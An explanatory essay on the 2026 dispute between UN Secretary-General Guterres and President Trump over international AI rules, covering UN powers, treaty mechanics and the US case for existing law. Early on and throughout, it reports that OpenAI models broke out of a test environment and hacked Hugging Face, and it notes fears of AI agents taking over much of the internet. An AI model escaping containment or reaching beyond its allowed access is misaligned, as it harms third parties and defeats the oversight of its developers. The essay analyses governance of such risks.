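# The UN Secretary-General's call for international AI rules and the US view that existing law is enough

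## The September 2026 disagreement and the background to it

In September 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), and Donald Trump, the president of the United States, publicly disagreed about what governments should do about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Guterres said that governments must work together to protect people from AI. Trump said that the United States already has the power it needs over AI companies, and eight days later he rejected international oversight of AI. The disagreement matters in practice because the United States and China lead AI development, and the United States has a veto in the Security Council, the UN body with the widest power to bind other states.

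The disagreement began with events at two AI companies. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, announced that he had resigned, in part because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

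On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. He proposed three steps, the last of which was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

On 14 September, Trump replied on his social network, Truth Social, that the United States already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*.

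At a press conference on 16 September, ahead of the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders, Guterres devoted nearly half of his remarks to AI. He said governments could not ignore the concerns of people "on the front lines of the development of AI" (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*).

On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme". The same day, in his last address to the Assembly as Secretary-General, Guterres urged leaders to regulate the technology, as Slodkowski reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

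On 23 September the Security Council held a session, organised by France, on AI and international security. It heard briefings from Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Guterres joined an existing dispute between the American president and some of the most prominent executives in American industry. According to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. Before the Assembly met, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither the United States nor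 China supported the appeal.

A short way to put the dispute is that Guterres wants binding international rules and Trump thinks existing rules are enough. Both phrases are summaries, and the next two sections make them exact. Guterres has asked for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but for something looser on the most capable AI models. The US position mixes a claim about what existing law can do with an objection to international control as such, and a person could easily hold one without the other. (Someone might think that US law has large gaps and still not want the UN to fill them.)

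### The terms of the argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. One such model can write software, answer a medical question and search a computer network for weaknesses. A model stops being frontier AI when better ones appear, although it is no less dangerous than before. Many worrying AI systems were never frontier AI. For example, a drone that picks its own targets may run on fairly basic software, which is one reason to keep the debate over autonomous weapons separate from the debate over frontier AI.

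A binding rule is one that states or companies have a legal duty to follow, such as a treaty in force or a statute. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no court or treaty body can enforce. One example, from Amodei's essay, is Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps to its safety practices. Anthropic could abandon this commitment without breaking a law, and its rivals need not copy it. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and a statute to that effect would be a binding rule. A legal duty does not guarantee compliance. States do break treaties, sometimes with little consequence, and companies do keep voluntary commitments when their reputation depends on them.

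The other distinction is between advance regulation and liability. Advance regulation imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as testing a model, obtaining a licence or reporting to an authority. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs. In the case of the July hack of Hugging Face, a rule requiring OpenAI to prove to an outside evaluator, before running the test, that its test environment was secure would be advance regulation. A lawsuit by Hugging Face to recover its cleanup costs would be an attempt to establish liability.

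The same incident shows why people care whether a government relies on liability or regulation. Amodei described the economic damage as minimal, so a claim for compensation would probably be small. But Amodei also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents, as badly behaved as those in July, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A regulator can act on harm that nearly happened or might happen next year, while compensation is only for harm that has already happened. However, the regulator may guess wrong and burden companies for nothing. Liability can also help prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

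Trump's phrase about criminal and regulatory power covers both sides of this distinction, since prosecutors mostly act after an offence, whereas regulators can act before or after. Some of the administration's actions fit neither description well. Roytburg noted that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. These decisions applied to one company and did not create a standing duty that every developer could know in advance and plan for.

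### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

Under Article 97 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, the Secretary-General is the organisation's "chief administrative officer". The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. The Secretary-General takes part in the meetings of the main UN bodies, performs the tasks they assign and reports to the Assembly every year. Article 100 forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government, so Guterres is free to contradict the president of the United States, the UN's host country. But he cannot make law or give orders to states, and he has no authority over private companies.

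The Secretary-General does have an audience and some power to bring people together. Guterres warned the General Assembly about AI as early as 2017, according to the timeline in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). In 2023 the UN set up an advisory body on AI with 39 members, among them technology executives, officials and academics. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) judge in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, helped to bring about two new UN institutions for AI. They are not disinterested, because their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had itself proposed an international panel to the advisory body. On this account the Secretary-General's influence is real but slow. The Assembly created the two institutions in 2025, eight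 years after his warning, the member states had to agree to them, and neither institution can make rules.

He can also act as a go-between. The United Nations uses the term "good offices" for the steps a Secretary-General takes, in public or in private, to stop disputes between states from arising or spreading. The Global Observatory's *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees* (2026) argues from the record of UN political missions since 1948 that this role becomes more central when the Security Council is divided. The Council is divided on AI, but that record comes from wars and political crises, and a mediator needs parties who want a settlement or can be persuaded to want one. Guterres has urged the countries at the frontier of AI to set up channels of contact and exchange information. He can offer to help with that, but the countries themselves have to be willing.

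The Secretary-General's strongest formal power comes from Article 99 of the United Nations Charter, which lets him bring to the Security Council any matter he believes may threaten international peace and security. The Council's president must then call a meeting, but the Council does not have to agree on anything. Guterres invoked the article over the war in Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire.

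Article 99 would add little for AI, because the subject already reaches the Council without it. The Council first met on AI in 2023. South Korea convened another session in September 2025, when it held the Council's monthly presidency (UN News, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025), and France organised the one in September 2026.

Guterres also has little time left, as his second five-year term ends on 31 December 2026, according to *UNO* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA. The Security Council recommends his successor, and the United States can veto any candidate. Any successor who might take up his AI proposals therefore needs at least the tolerance of the United States, which objects to those proposals.

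### How international rules acquire force

States usually make binding international rules by treaty. They negotiate and sign a text, and each state then ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound. To ratify a treaty, the US president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. A treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications its text requires, and it binds only the states that have ratified it.

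The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it, so it doesn't oblige any of them to give up their warheads. A treaty on frontier AI that the United States and China did not join would likewise not bind the two leading countries. Treaties also bind states directly and companies only indirectly, so a government that has promised to make its AI developers test their models will normally need a domestic law requiring them to do so.

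A General Assembly resolution is much easier to obtain, since no state has a veto there, but it has much less force. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly discusses issues and makes recommendations, which states may lawfully ignore even if they voted for them. The Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military uses of AI which affirm that international law applies to such uses. These resolutions may shape what governments regard as acceptable and can prepare the ground for a treaty, but they do not by themselves require any army to change its equipment.

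The Assembly does have authority over the UN's own affairs, including its budget and the bodies it sets up, and it used that authority in 2025 to create the two AI institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) is a group of 40 people from around the world who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities, benefits and risks for all member states. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, appeared with Guterres at the launch of its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a forum in which every member state can take part, alongside researchers and civil society groups. It held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

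That leaves the Security Council, which has 15 members. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions, including those that had no seat on it at the time. In 2004 the Council used this power to require every state to pass laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could legally do something similar for AI if it found a threat to international peace. That would be politically harder than the 2004 decision, which left the permanent members' own arsenals alone. A rule on frontier AI would fall first on companies in the United States and China, both permanent members.

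Under Article 27, a decision of this kind needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal can still let it pass by abstaining. These rules did not come into play at the 23 September session, because briefings and speeches to the Council are not binding. For a binding decision to pass, the United States would have had to vote in favour or abstain, and the US president had dismissed international oversight of AI the day before.

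## What the Secretary-General asks for and why

Guterres wants common tests, shared information and a framework with independent oversight for frontier AI. In his speeches and press remarks from July to November 2026, he left open whether any of these should be legally binding on states or companies. His only request for a binding agreement concerns weapons.

### His requests, sorted by legal force

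The binding agreement would cover lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their targets without human control. In his Geneva speech of 6 July 2026, Guterres called them morally repugnant and said that international law must ban them, according to the UN transcript, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. On 24 November he told the Security Council that states should urgently start negotiating a "legally binding instrument" (a treaty or something like it), according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

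States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that may violate humanitarian law. Guterres wanted clear regulations and prohibitions by 2026, as Global Issues reported in *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025). Five weeks before the end of that year, he was still asking for negotiations to begin.

His main request on frontier AI is the AI Risk Management Framework. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, he asked member states to "develop within the next year" a "principles-based multilateral framework" with independent and credible oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of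 advanced models, and help for countries that could not implement these measures alone (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) gives the full list).

A "framework" may or may not be a treaty. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a treaty, but the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that contains principles for governing AI, is not. "Principles-based" suggests something closer to the Compact. "Independent oversight" suggests something closer to a treaty, since an overseer with no right to see a model or a company's records has to rely on the company's goodwill. At Bridgetown, Guterres did not say who would do the overseeing or what would happen to a state that ignored the findings.

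Press summaries have often gone further than the Secretary-General did. AFP's opening sentence said he had called on the world's nations to "adopt a mechanism", and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) said he had asked them to establish the framework by next year. His own wording was weaker. He used "develop", but on the same day he also said that states should "begin discussions", as allAfrica reported, and the next day he spoke to the Security Council of "working toward" a framework. A government could do either of the last two by sending diplomats to a year of meetings. The common claim that he wants leaders to "regulate" AI is fair but incomplete, since regulation can be national and the claim doesn't mention a treaty.

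Several of Guterres's requests could be part of the framework or go ahead without it. He wants common baselines for frontier AI, meaning a minimum level of safety that countries would expect of any such system, and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. Suppose an American company tests whether its model can break into a hospital's network, while a Chinese company tests its own model on different tasks with a different pass mark. A health ministry in Kenya choosing between the two models cannot tell which is safer. If both companies used the same tasks, it could, and each country could still write its own law on what to do with a model that failed. Guterres seems to have this combination of shared tests and separate national laws in mind. He asked for comparable evaluations and common terminology but accepted that national approaches may differ, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief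 calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

He also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they can learn from one another, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The July break-in at Hugging Face was a serious incident. In a near miss, a model might find the same way out of its test environment, but its engineers would notice in time. Companies have little reason to publicise a near miss, although their rivals could learn nearly as much from it as from a real break-in.

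The Secretary-General makes another request only to the countries at the frontier of AI, mainly the United States and China. On 16 September he said they should set up "mechanisms of contact, of exchange of information and some common guardrails", Slodkowski reported. Six days later he compared the task to the Cold War, when nuclear rivals developed ways to reduce misunderstandings and manage escalation, according to Moyo (2026) in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. The comparison also leaves the legal form open, because the Cold War produced both hotlines and arms control treaties.

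The Secretary-General's direct requests to companies have the least legal force, because the commitments would be voluntary. In Geneva he proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for any system that a child can reach. Companies would test the systems for child safety under independent oversight, keep them from generating sexual images of children, and make them stop and connect a child in distress to a human. He had already asked every major AI company to publish its carbon, water and land use and to commit to running all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

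### How the requests changed between 2023 and 2026

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body to help govern the technology. He mentioned three possible models with very different powers: the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science but has no regulatory power.

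That November, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he asked for global oversight based on the UN Charter's principles and for a "sustained and structured conversation" about risks (UN News, *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*, 2023).

His advisory body then chose the modest end of the range. Its final report of September 2024 did not recommend a new agency with inspectors. It proposed, among other things, an exchange for technical standards, a framework for sharing data and a small AI office inside the UN. Guterres said that he fully supported the recommendations, according to a United Nations transcript. The institutions of 2025 follow the same modest line: the Scientific Panel resembles the climate panel, and the Global Dialogue is a place to talk. (The first session of the Dialogue was never meant to produce a treaty,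 as GDN Online noted at the time.)

In these years Guterres spoke at least as much about sharing AI's benefits as about its dangers. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he warned of a world of "haves and have-nots" (Guterres, 2025, *Secretary-General, at Action Summit, urges working together so AI expedites sustainable development*). A year later, in India, he asked countries to align their "technical baselines" and called for "less hype, less fear" and more evidence, as quoted in Open's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation, Calls for Facts Over Hype*.

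By July 2026 Guterres had narrowed the baselines to frontier systems. His Geneva speech still covered electricity use and computing power for poor countries as much as dangerous models, and it did not suggest that anyone should slow down. That suggestion came in September, after Amodei's essay. On 16 September Guterres listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality, and said that states needed a way to identify when more powerful systems require stronger safeguards. On 22 September he spoke of "responsible pacing" and asked for work towards the framework, as Moyo reported. In Bridgetown he set the one-year deadline for the framework and added that AI models should not develop faster than the capacity to control their safety.

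After 2023, his requests about institutions became smaller and his requests about frontier AI became more specific. He most likely scaled back the institutional requests because member states were willing to create a panel and a forum and not much more. The industry considerably influenced his requests about frontier AI, since he began talking about pacing within days of the companies doing so. He also had a larger audience. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's 2026 gathering, compared with three in 2017.

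### His argument, premise by premise

Guterres has never set out his case as a formal argument. Most of it is in his press conference of 16 September, which Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), and the rest comes from Geneva, Bridgetown and the Security Council. Put as strongly as his words allow, it runs as follows:

1. A government's first duty is to protect its citizens, and that includes protecting them from AI. (Moral)
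2. Many of the people who build the most capable systems warn that development is outrunning their understanding of the risks. (Factual)
3. AI and its risks cross borders, so no government can fully protect its citizens by acting alone. (Factual)
4. Companies compete for profit and states compete for power, and this competition pushes safeguards down. (Factual)
5. Voluntary pauses do not solve the problem if only a few developers join them, nobody can check them and they apply unevenly. (Factual)
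6. Most countries bear the risks of AI but have little say over it (factual), and those who bear a risk should have a say in it. (Moral)
7. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (factual), and the same standard should apply to AI. (Moral)

The Secretary-General concludes that governments should agree on common safety measures for frontier AI, put them under independent oversight, hold AI companies to account and give every country a voice.

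The duty to protect citizens is the least controversial premise, and it does not by itself require international cooperation. Guterres accepts this, and said on 16 September that "national action is essential" and that global coordination is indispensable too, according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). Trump's reply to Amodei seems to rest on the same duty, since boasting of power over the companies would have little point if the government never had reason to use it.

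The builders' warnings are somewhat credible because slowing down would cost the builders money. But a warning can also help a company by advertising how powerful its product is, and it may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The builders also disagree with each other. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the calls for a slowdown, and Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax", as AsiaOne reported. Guterres claims only that the warnings are too risky for governments to ignore. That could be right even if the warnings turn out to be exaggerated, provided there is a real chance that they are not. A later section covers the quality of the evidence.

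The premise about borders supports cooperation between states as well as national action, but it does not show that a treaty is needed, because states have other ways to deal with a foreign risk. Two of these came up at Bridgetown, allAfrica reported. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said the terms of sale should let a country that buys access to an AI model cut it off in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before entering a market. National law could impose both requirements. But neither would help much if an AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados using a model that nobody there had bought. The government would then need help from the country where the developer is based.

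Together, the premises about competition and voluntary pauses give the strongest support for binding rules. If one company stopped training larger models for six months, its rivals could carry on and take its customers, and its investors might complain. The next company considering a pause could see this and decide against it. The same could happen between countries, where the problem is harder because neither government can see into the other's data centres. Each may then keep building, although both would rather slow down together. Guterres acknowledged this problem when he said that slowing down would take "more than good intentions". A later section tests whether AI competition works like this.

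Even here, Guterres's words support checking compliance more directly than they support making the rules law. Two governments could inspect each other's compliance with a political deal that has no legal force, while a treaty without inspections would leave each side unsure whether the other was complying. The case for a treaty also depends on assuming either that states keep legal promises better than political ones, or that they will not allow intrusive inspections without a legal text. Both assumptions are plausible, but Guterres has not argued for either.

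The Secretary-General's case has a weak point. If voluntary pauses fail because nobody has to keep them, a voluntary framework might fail for the same reason. His best reply is that he objected to the pauses specifically because they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. A framework that included every country would not be isolated, independent oversight would make it at least partly verifiable, and common baselines would make it apply evenly. But a government could still leave when complying became burdensome, which is when the competition he describes would be most intense. Someone who fully accepted his account of the race should therefore probably want more than he has asked for.

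The Secretary-General said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, which is good support for his claim that most countries have little say. There is also some evidence that the risks differ from place to place. A brief that the Scientific Panel released on the eve of the summit found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but not in a language its developer hardly tested.

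The moral half of that premise supports a forum like the Global Dialogue but does not favour a treaty over other arrangements. It is also in tension with his request that the leading AI powers agree on guardrails between themselves. In Shanghai in July he had said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, as reported in UN News' *Guterres* (2026). These positions can be compatible if the leading powers deal with the emergencies that only they can prevent and the wider membership shapes the standing rules. He has not set out this division, and a country like Barbados might reasonably worry that the leading powers would settle everything important before the wider membership met.

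The Secretary-General compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy to argue that its makers should be held accountable. In Geneva, and again before the Security Council in November, he said that people trust these technologies because "we acted to hold their makers to account". He gave medicines and toys as examples of products that must be proven safe before they reach children, and said that AI reached children before anyone asked what it would do to them. This is an argument for requiring proof of safety before AI is sold. The comparison is also a reply to the complaint that rules hold back innovation, because fewer people would fly if they thought that nobody inspected the planes.

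The comparison with aviation, nuclear energy and medicine is less clear as an argument for international rules. National authorities do most of the daily licensing and inspection in all three industries. Aviation also has a treaty and a UN agency that sets common standards, and nuclear energy has treaties and international inspectors. Medicine mostly relies on national regulators, who have aligned many of their guidelines but still decide for themselves whether to approve a drug. An American official could accept the whole comparison and conclude that the United States needs a national AI regulator similar to its drug regulator, with no role for the UN.

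The historical claim is also too simple. Aircraft earned trust partly because engineers made them crash less often, and regulation was one of several causes of that improvement. Nuclear energy is an odd example because strict rules have not made everyone trust it. Germany, for example, closed its last reactors in 2023. Regulators in these fields also broadly know what to measure, such as how much stress a wing can take. People disagree about how to measure frontier AI, which may be why common evaluation methods come so early in his list of requests.

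The premises strongly support cooperation but give weaker support to a binding treaty on frontier AI, which roughly matches what he has requested. For autonomous weapons he relies on a different, mainly moral argument that a machine should never decide to kill a person. If that is right, a ban makes sense however well the weapons work, and a voluntary commitment would be a strange response to something he considers absolutely unacceptable.

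### The UN's interest in the matter

When Guterres calls for more global coordination, he is also calling for a larger role for the organisation he runs. A sceptic could say that AI offers the UN a way to regain lost influence, and his record gives this objection some support. In 2024 he backed a new AI office at the UN. In 2025, when he launched the Global Dialogue, he called the UN the world's "principal venue" for collective attention to AI (Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). He has also proposed a global fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, and at Bridgetown he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead. Slodkowski described Guterres's decade in office as an attempt to make the UN a forum for governing new technologies while major powers increasingly bypassed it.

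The Secretary-General could reply that an interested party can still be right, and that anyone can check whether AI risks cross borders without trusting him. He gains little personally, since he is about to leave office, though the UN might still gain. Some of his requests would not enlarge the UN at all. For example, the United States and China could set up channels of contact without UN officials present. He has also been frank about the UN's weaknesses, saying at Bridgetown that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to a small number of companies and people.

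People outside the UN have asked for similar things, which also helps the Secretary-General's case. At the Security Council session of 23 September, Altman called for common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do and for systems to report incidents rapidly, and Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Their support has some value, but none of them is neutral, because Altman and Amodei run companies that the rules would affect and Bengio co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

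The objection is stronger against the claim that the UN should lead. Guterres's reason is that the UN is the only body in which the whole world is represented. That is a good reason for it to host a debate about whose interests count, but a much weaker reason for it to test frontier models. Testing needs engineers, computing power and access to the companies' systems, and a group of national institutes might do it better. His request for independent oversight allows either arrangement, so a government that distrusts the UN could accept most of his argument and still want someone else to do the work.

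## The US position that existing powers are enough

Trump distrusts the UN, but his objection is much broader. In September 2026 he said that the United States needs no new AI rules at home and will not accept international ones. His officials have argued the case more carefully than he has in his short, combative statements. The administration's conduct since January 2025 has departed somewhat from both his position and theirs.

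### What Trump said

In his post of 14 September, Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". KSL reported that he also said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He named no statute or agency. His one example was Anthropic. He said the administration had already stopped its chief executive from doing bad or potentially bad things. In another post that day, he attributed the worries to America's lead in AI and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). AP noted that AI construction has accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term.

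Trump's post used the word "power", which is a different claim from saying that existing law is enough. If existing law is enough, statutes forbid the dangerous conduct and courts enforce them whoever is in office. Relying on a strong president makes safety depend on how one person chooses to act, which even someone with great faith in American courts might not want.

*Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September, less than an hour after Guterres. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) transcribes his remarks on AI. Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and renamed the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He said that whoever wins the race for it wins, and that the United States leads China "by a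 lot". He also said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

He was less clear about enforcement. He said the government had already used the Department of Justice "very powerfully" on this subject, and that other law enforcement bodies would rein things in if they had to. Moments later he said of AI, "We're gonna encourage it, not rein it in." The remarks are consistent if he meant that the government would use its powers only when necessary. But he did not say what the Justice Department had done, so nobody can judge from the speech how well those powers work.

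Trump also said that the people warning about AI were the same people who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Borenstein traced the global warming claim to a 2018 UN report on the danger of warming by more than 1.5°C, which did not predict that everyone would die. Trump was also wrong about who was warning about AI, since Amodei and Altman build it for a living. If the danger were a hoax, the government would have little need for tremendous powers over the companies. The rest of Trump's position is worth examining only if we assume there is some danger.

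### Four claims that are easy to run together

Trump's statements contain four claims about rules. Each could be true even if the others were false, and each is compatible with some kind of new rule.

| Claim | What the United States could still do if only this claim were true |
|---|---|
| Existing US law is enough | Join an agreement that brings other countries' laws up to the American level |
| International control threatens US sovereignty | Pass a strict AI statute of its own |
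| New rules would slow growth | Adopt any rule that prevents more harm than it costs |
| Restraint would help China | Restrain its own companies if China verifiably did the same |

If existing US law is enough, new domestic rules are redundant but not necessarily harmful. The claim does not depend on whether UN oversight is harmful, compliance is expensive or China has an AI industry. It also concerns only the United States, and good American law does not improve the law of a country from which someone attacks an American hospital.

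Trump hardly argued the sovereignty claim in the passage on AI, relying mostly on the word "globalist". Elsewhere in the speech he told the UN to stop imposing the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). If he meant that the UN could force rules on the United States, he was wrong, since the United States can decline to ratify a treaty and can veto a Security Council decision. A better version of the objection is that international evaluators of frontier AI might need to see trade secrets and military weaknesses, and American voters could not remove an evaluator who misused them. This is a serious objection to an inspectorate, but it hardly applies to a shared list of test methods or a hotline to Beijing.

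The claim that new rules would slow growth could be true even if US law had dangerous gaps. Congress would then have to weigh slower growth against the harm a rule prevented. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. If current law already made companies test their models as carefully as a new statute would, the statute would add little more than paperwork. The more a new rule would slow companies down, the more it must require something that current law does not.

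The China claim is a reason for the United States not to slow down alone, but if anything it is also a reason to seek an agreement under which both countries slow down and each can check on the other. The claim also counts against using the powers Trump already has. When his administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, it held back an American company just as a new statute would have. Altman, whose company has as much to lose as any, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination, AP reported.

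### The best case for general law

The White House gave Congress a fuller argument on 20 March 2026 in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026). It asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", preferring to rely on existing regulators with expertise in their own subjects and on industry-led standards. It also asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules.

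The legal idea is much older. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge and legal scholar, criticised proposals for a special law of the internet in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. Courts can decide cases about horse sales, kicks and veterinary bills under the ordinary law of contract and injury, so they don't need a separate law of the horse. The same reasoning applies to many uses of AI. A swindler who clones a grandson's voice to empty a pensioner's bank account commits fraud, just as he would by imitating the voice himself. A legislature that wrote a statute specifically about voice cloning would have to rewrite it when swindlers adopted a new method.

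Existing agencies also know their fields. A system that reads X-rays and one that approves loans may use the same underlying model, but they fail in different ways, and a medical regulator understands a missed tumour better than a general AI office would. DHInsights, which covers digital health, cited the Food and Drug Administration as an example of the agencies the White House would rely on.

Defenders of general law add that early rules make mistaken guesses hard to correct. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, on the theory that more training made a model more dangerous. By late 2024 developers were getting large improvements by letting models compute for longer while answering a question, which the threshold did not measure. However, the order let the Commerce Department change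 the threshold, so the example supports rules that a regulator can revise quickly at least as well as it supports having no rules.

The argument that regulation favors large companies comes from Trump's own officials. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said that when a big incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whom it would benefit. That October, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture" strategy, meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would suit it. The argument is plausible, because a compliance department that costs $5 million a year would be a trivial expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. However, a statute can exempt small developers, and the White House's alternative of "industry-led" standards also favors the largest companies, because they have the staff and money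 to write them.

Finally, courts and agencies can learn case by case. The administration believes training AI on copyrighted works is lawful but, according to DHInsights, wants Congress to let the courts settle the question. A judge hears evidence from both sides of a real dispute, and courts can confine a bad ruling or overturn it on appeal more easily than Congress can repeal a bad statute. This approach works well when there are many disputes and each does limited damage, but badly for the disaster Amodei fears, where the first case could involve hundreds of billions of dollars.

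Together, these arguments make a good case against a single statute for everything that uses AI, but they are much weaker when applied to frontier AI. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July, they were not being used for medicine or lending, and no industry-specific agency was the obvious one to have inspected the test beforehand. The law firm McGuireWoods also found, in *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations*, that the framework mostly does not address regulatory enforcement.

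The White House does want new federal law in some areas. In the same framework, it asked Congress for new protections for children, including age checks and parental controls. It also asked Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to the business news site PYMNTS. In a statement quoted by ESG Dive, it warned that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm innovation.

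Guterres makes nearly the same argument about national laws, since AI crosses national borders as easily as state borders and a patchwork of national laws is also a nuisance. The White House can reasonably reply that Americans in every state elect the federal government, and the Constitution gives it authority over commerce between the states, while there is no elected world government. But this reply only concerns who may legitimately make the rules. One set of rules can still work better than many, and governments could agree on one without creating an authority above them.

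### How the policy changed from 2025 to 2026

Trump began by removing rules, revoking Biden's order in January 2025. At the Paris summit the following month, Vance said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. In July the administration released an AI Action Plan, a federal programme for keeping the American lead. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the three executive orders that came with it. One sped up the building of data centres and another promoted exports of American AI. The third told federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. Even at its most hands-off, the administration was willing to use federal purchasing to influence what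 companies built.

The US hardened its international position at the UN that September. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He said the way forward lay in the independence and sovereignty of nations, stating the sovereignty claim more clearly than Trump did a year later. Yet the day before, Trump had evidently been open to some international checks, at least those carried out by AI. The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025) reports that he urged world leaders to stop developing biological and nuclear weapons and suggested that an AI-powered verification system could offer some protection.

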